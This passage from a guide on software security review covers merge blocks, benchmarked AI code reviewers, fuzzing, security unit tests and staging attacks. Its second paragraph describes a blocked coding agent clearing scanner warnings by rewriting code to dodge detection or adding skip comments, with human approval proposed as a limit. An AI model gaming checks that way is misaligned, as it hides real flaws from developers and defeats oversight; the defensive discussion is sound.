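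A merge block stops a change until its warnings are gone, so nobody can overlook them. But it works badly when many of the warnings are false. At 5% precision, 19 of every 20 warnings would hold up sound code, and developers would soon ask for exceptions or switch the block off. Blocking makes more sense for a few rules that the team has already found reliable on its own code, and only for warnings that the change introduced. GitHub similarly refuses uploads that contain recognisable keys.

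An agent whose merge is blocked also has a strong incentive to clear the warning by any means available. It might rewrite the code until the scanner no longer detects the pattern, or add a comment that tells the scanner to skip the line. A team can limit this by requiring a person to approve every such comment and every change to the scanner's rules.

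## What do AI reviewers and tests on running code catch?

The invented shop's order page shows any order to any logged-in customer, and nothing in its code would match a scanner's rules. An AI reviewer can find this flaw by working out whose orders the page should show. A test on the running program can find it by logging in as one customer and requesting another customer's order.

### How an AI reviewer works

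An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a pull request and comments on it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, describe one called PRGuard that works in separate steps. On the order page, they would go roughly like this:

1. Ordinary software gathers code related to the change, such as the functions it calls and pages that do a similar job. Here it finds the shop's invoice page.
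2. The model describes what the change does and lists what it can't tell yet.
3. The model states a suspected flaw: a customer can read a stranger's order by changing the number in the address.
4. In a separate request, the model checks each part of that claim against the code. The invoice page checks `customer_id`, which suggests that the order page should too.
5. A fixed rule sets the verdict. PRGuard blocks the change if the code supports the whole claim and only comments if part of the evidence is missing.

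Unlike PRGuard, some AI reviewers run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI report that a reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

### Early comparisons with scanners

The first AI reviewers were poor at finding vulnerabilities. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested an early 2025 preview of Copilot's reviewer on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code. It made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style.

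General language models did much better in a test by Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*. They ran three models and three scanners on ten small C# projects with 63 known flaws. These are the totals for all ten projects:

| Tool | Flaws found | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube (scanner) | 13 | 21% | 2 | 87% |
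| CodeQL (scanner) | 21 | 33% | 5 | 81% |
| Snyk Code (scanner) | 42 | 67% | 15 | 74% |
| Mistral Large | 48 | 76% | 13 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 83% | 18 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 87% | 19 | 74% |

The models also have higher precision in the paper's averages, mainly because the paper counts a scanner's precision as zero for any project where the scanner reported nothing. In the totals across projects, the models' advantage is in recall.

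The projects averaged only about 4,200 characters and six flaws each, so they contained little sound code that could trigger a false alarm. Precision would probably be much lower in an ordinary project. The models also identified the right file but the wrong line, and sometimes flagged the latest version of a package as outdated.

### Finding the flaw in a new change

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested current models on 265 real changes to nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of them had introduced a vulnerability that someone later reported. The models received each change, its description and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw. A comment counted as catching the flaw only if it explained the actual cause.

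| Model | Recall | Minutes per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78% | 12.6 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76% | 3.3 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | 20.8 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | 1.4 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 5.5 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 2.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55% | 2.7 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32% | 11.5 | $3.33 |

The differences between the top four models are too small to rank them. Their first comment identified the flaw only about half the time, so a developer who read only that comment would have missed many flaws that the model found in later ones.

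In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. One nine-line change to curl let curl keep using memory after releasing it. All eight models commented on the right file, but four warned that the program never released the memory, which is the opposite mistake. A developer who acted on that warning could have left the real flaw in place.

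The models found nearly three quarters of the memory flaws on average, but only about half of the logic errors. They found about 70% of flaws whose cause was in one file, but less than 40% of those whose cause was spread over five or more.

Specialised security tools didn't reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing, and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points at about ten times the cost. It found six flaws that none of the eight models had found alone, but in each case the correct comment was one of more than a dozen it made.

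Each model reviewed each change only once, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure precision. The models also reviewed repaired versions of the changes, but those reviews don't show how many false alarms the models raise. The models often wrote nearly the same comment about a repaired change as about the original, and the grading didn't record whether a comment wrongly reported the removed flaw.

### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

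A reviewer can also block a dangerous change for another reason and miss the danger. In one case that Chen and colleagues describe, a new feature let users resume a saved AI session by its ID but didn't check which project the session belonged to. The commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how a web page displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the saved sessions open to users from other projects.

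Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit with PRGuard, which ran on a DeepSeek model, on 31 vulnerable changes. CodeRabbit blocked 24 and identified the flaw in 16, while PRGuard blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22. Of the 14 flaws that were missing checks, CodeRabbit identified 3 and PRGuard identified 9. CodeQL had suitable rules for 21 of the 31 changes but identified none of the flaws.

This comparison favours PRGuard, because PRGuard itself had found 12 of the 31 flaws while running on a different model. Each reviewer identified 12 of the other 19, so the results don't show that PRGuard is better in general. A third of CodeRabbit's blocks were for the wrong reason, which makes the number of blocked changes a poor measure of a security reviewer.

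PRGuard also blocked 4 or 5 of 50 safe changes, depending on the model. When the researchers ran it a second time on 44 changes, its verdict differed for up to a quarter of them. A developer whose change is blocked could run the reviewer again and hope for approval, so a team should keep the findings from every run.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They weigh the value of a comment like this:

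P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs half an hour to check a reviewer's comment, and a false alarm wastes another half hour (these numbers are invented). If a comment would save one hour when correct, it is worth making only if it has at least a 67% chance of being correct. If it would prevent a break-in that takes 20 hours to clean up, a 5% chance is enough. A security reviewer can therefore justify more false alarms than a reviewer of ordinary bugs. But this calculation ignores that a developer who has read 19 false alarms may not read the twentieth comment.

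### Searching a whole repository

Some flaws arise from more than one pull request. One change may add vulnerable code that is switched off, and a later change may switch it on. A reviewer who sees each change separately could reasonably approve both, so a team also needs to search the whole repository.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested models on pull request review and repository search, using real vulnerabilities from Airbnb's code. The best model at review found 57% of 40 flaws in the pull requests that introduced them. A different model did best at searching the repository, finding 69% of 49 flaws. The two sets of flaws differed slightly and the margins of error were about 12 to 15 percentage points, so the figures don't show that searching a repository is easier. The researchers had also improved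 the reviewer's instructions by studying its failures, which may have raised its score on these cases.

Other repository searches produced many more doubtful reports. In *Revelio* (2026), Claude Code searched 100 projects for memory flaws, mostly using Claude Opus 4.7. It found 53% of the known flaws, and 49% of its reports were false alarms. *PROBE* (2026) tested searches for bugs of any kind in five projects. Claude Opus 5 found 21% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, and 10% of its reports matched one of those bugs. Some of the other reports may have described real bugs that nobody had fixed yet.

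The cost of a search depends heavily on how the tool works. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* reports that Anthropic's product Claude Security cost $72.55 for each real flaw it found, while a model with a guided prompt cost $0.77 and was about as accurate. Semgrep sells a competing product, so an independent group should repeat the test. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* estimates that running Mythos Preview continuously could cost up to $500,000 a year per employee. In *VulnGym* (2026), the most expensive combination of model and agent program found the fewest flaws.

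Anthropic limits the cost of Claude Security by scanning the whole repository thoroughly once and then running lighter scans when new commits arrive.

### Does a reviewer share the author's blind spots?

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it might overlook the same flaw twice. But a review by the same model can still help, because agents often recognise flaws in their own code when asked, even though they rarely mention them while writing it. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave older models 89 flawed programs that the same models had written, and the models identified 70 of them as vulnerable. However, every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have got a perfect score.

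OpenAI's reviewer and its coding agent Codex run on the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a larger share of known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. The reviewer may miss the same kinds of problems that Codex misses when writing code, but the problems in Codex's code may also have been harder to find.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers from different companies. They reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The table shows how many of these errors two separate reviews found between them.

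| Reviewers | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 43% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 52% |

Adding GPT-5.4 to Claude was significantly better than using Claude twice, but not significantly better than using GPT-5.4 twice. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage, because the program matched reviews to errors partly by keywords, and the errors were described in Korean while many of Claude's reviews were in English. Only a third of the material was code, and most of the errors had nothing to do with security.

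Different models can still miss the same flaws. In the first round of reviews, Claude found 37% of Song's planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%. Together they found 57%, but they would have found 64% if their misses had been independent. The pattern is stronger in the results from Yang and colleagues, where the four best models all missed 24 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed only about one. The other four models caught just one of those 24.

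Models may share these blind spots because they were trained on similar code. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models given the same tasks made the same types of mistake in the same places, although the study covered only nine scripts. A second model is an easy check to add, but a team will probably gain more from a check that works differently, such as attacking the running program.

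### Security unit tests

A security unit test is an ordinary automated test that checks whether the program refuses something it should refuse. This one covers the order page, where order 1042 belongs to Tom:

```
def test_customer_cannot_read_another_order():
    log_in_as("anna")
    response = client.get("/orders/1042")
    assert response.status_code == 404
```

The test fails on the insecure version because Anna receives Tom's order. It needs two test accounts and an order, and it takes a fraction of a second, so the team can run it on every pull request. If an agent later removes the ownership check, the test fails again.

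Such a test finds only the flaw its author had in mind. A developer who forgot that orders are private won't write it, and an agent that left out the check may leave out the test too. A team can reduce this risk by first listing the rules, such as who may read each type of record, and then requiring a test for each one.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for failures. Many fuzzers start with a valid input, change parts of it at random, and keep any version that makes the program run code it hadn't run before. They can reach situations that no developer thought to test.

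Blain and Noiseux found lines like this in the C code of all seven models they tested:

```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for `n` numbers of four bytes each. If `n` comes from an uploaded file, an attacker can set it to 1,073,741,825. The program then needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, which is too large for a 32-bit size and wraps around to 4. The program reserves room for one number and then writes far past the end of it.

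A fuzzer can find such a value without any information about the flaw. It needs a way to pass inputs to the code and a clear sign of failure. Developers often add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it uses memory it shouldn't. Fuzzing therefore works well for finding memory flaws and crashes. It would normally miss the open order page, because showing the wrong customer's order doesn't cause a crash.

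### Attacking a staging copy

A staging copy is a separate installation of the application, ideally with the same settings as the real one but with invented customer data. A person or an AI agent can attack it without harming anyone, and can find flaws that appear only when the parts work together, such as a database that accepts requests from strangers.

It also needs the most preparation. The application has to start, and the attacker needs accounts with different permissions and some data to try to steal. The staging settings also have to match those of the live site. If row-level security is on in the staging database but off in the live one, the attack will fail on staging but work on the live site.

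| Test | What it needs | What it confirms best |
|---|---|---|
| Security unit test | A rule someone has thought of, and test data | Missing permission checks, injection, the return of an old flaw |
| Fuzzing | A way to feed in inputs, and a clear sign of failure | Memory flaws and crashes |
| Attack on a staging copy | A running application with realistic accounts, data and settings | Access control, injection and misconfigurations |

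AI reviewers and attacks work well together, because the reviewer flags possible flaws and an attack tests whether they are real. Chen and colleagues used PRGuard on about 80 past changes to real projects, and it blocked 19. The researchers confirmed a flaw in 14 by reading the code, then built working attacks for 12, all on their own test installations.

One of these was nearly the same as the flaw in the invented shop. A payment add-on accepted an order number from any visitor without checking whose order it was. The researchers showed that a stranger could change the delivery address on another customer's order, and the vendor confirmed the flaw.

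Harmless test attacks also helped Deng and colleagues screen suspected flaws in their survey of live vibe-coded applications. People confirmed 92% of the suspected flaws that remained.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful test attack is stronger evidence that a flaw exists than a failed one is that it doesn't, because a failed attack leaves other inputs untested. Suppose, for illustration, that a page has a 40% chance of having a certain flaw, and that the attack succeeds on 60% of pages with the flaw and wrongly reports success on 1% of pages without it. A success raises the chance that the page has the flaw to 98%, while a failure lowers it only to 21%.

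An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the program's own protections. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven flaws in AI-written programs and succeeded with six. The seventh program unpacked archives without checking the file names, but Python 3.12 stopped the attack with an error. The flawed code might still be exploitable with an older version of Python. Similarly, most current computers use 64-bit sizes, so the line in the memory example would request about four gigabytes instead of wrapping around. A fuzzer on such a machine would miss a flaw that still exists on a small 32-bit device.

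A test may wrongly report a leak because the page was meant to be public or the test account belonged to an administrator. For most of their 265 cases, Yang and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by running the same attack on three versions of the program. The attack had to fail before the change that introduced the flaw, succeed after it, and fail again once developers had fixed the flaw. A team can do the same whenever it fixes a vulnerability, then keep the attack as a security unit test.
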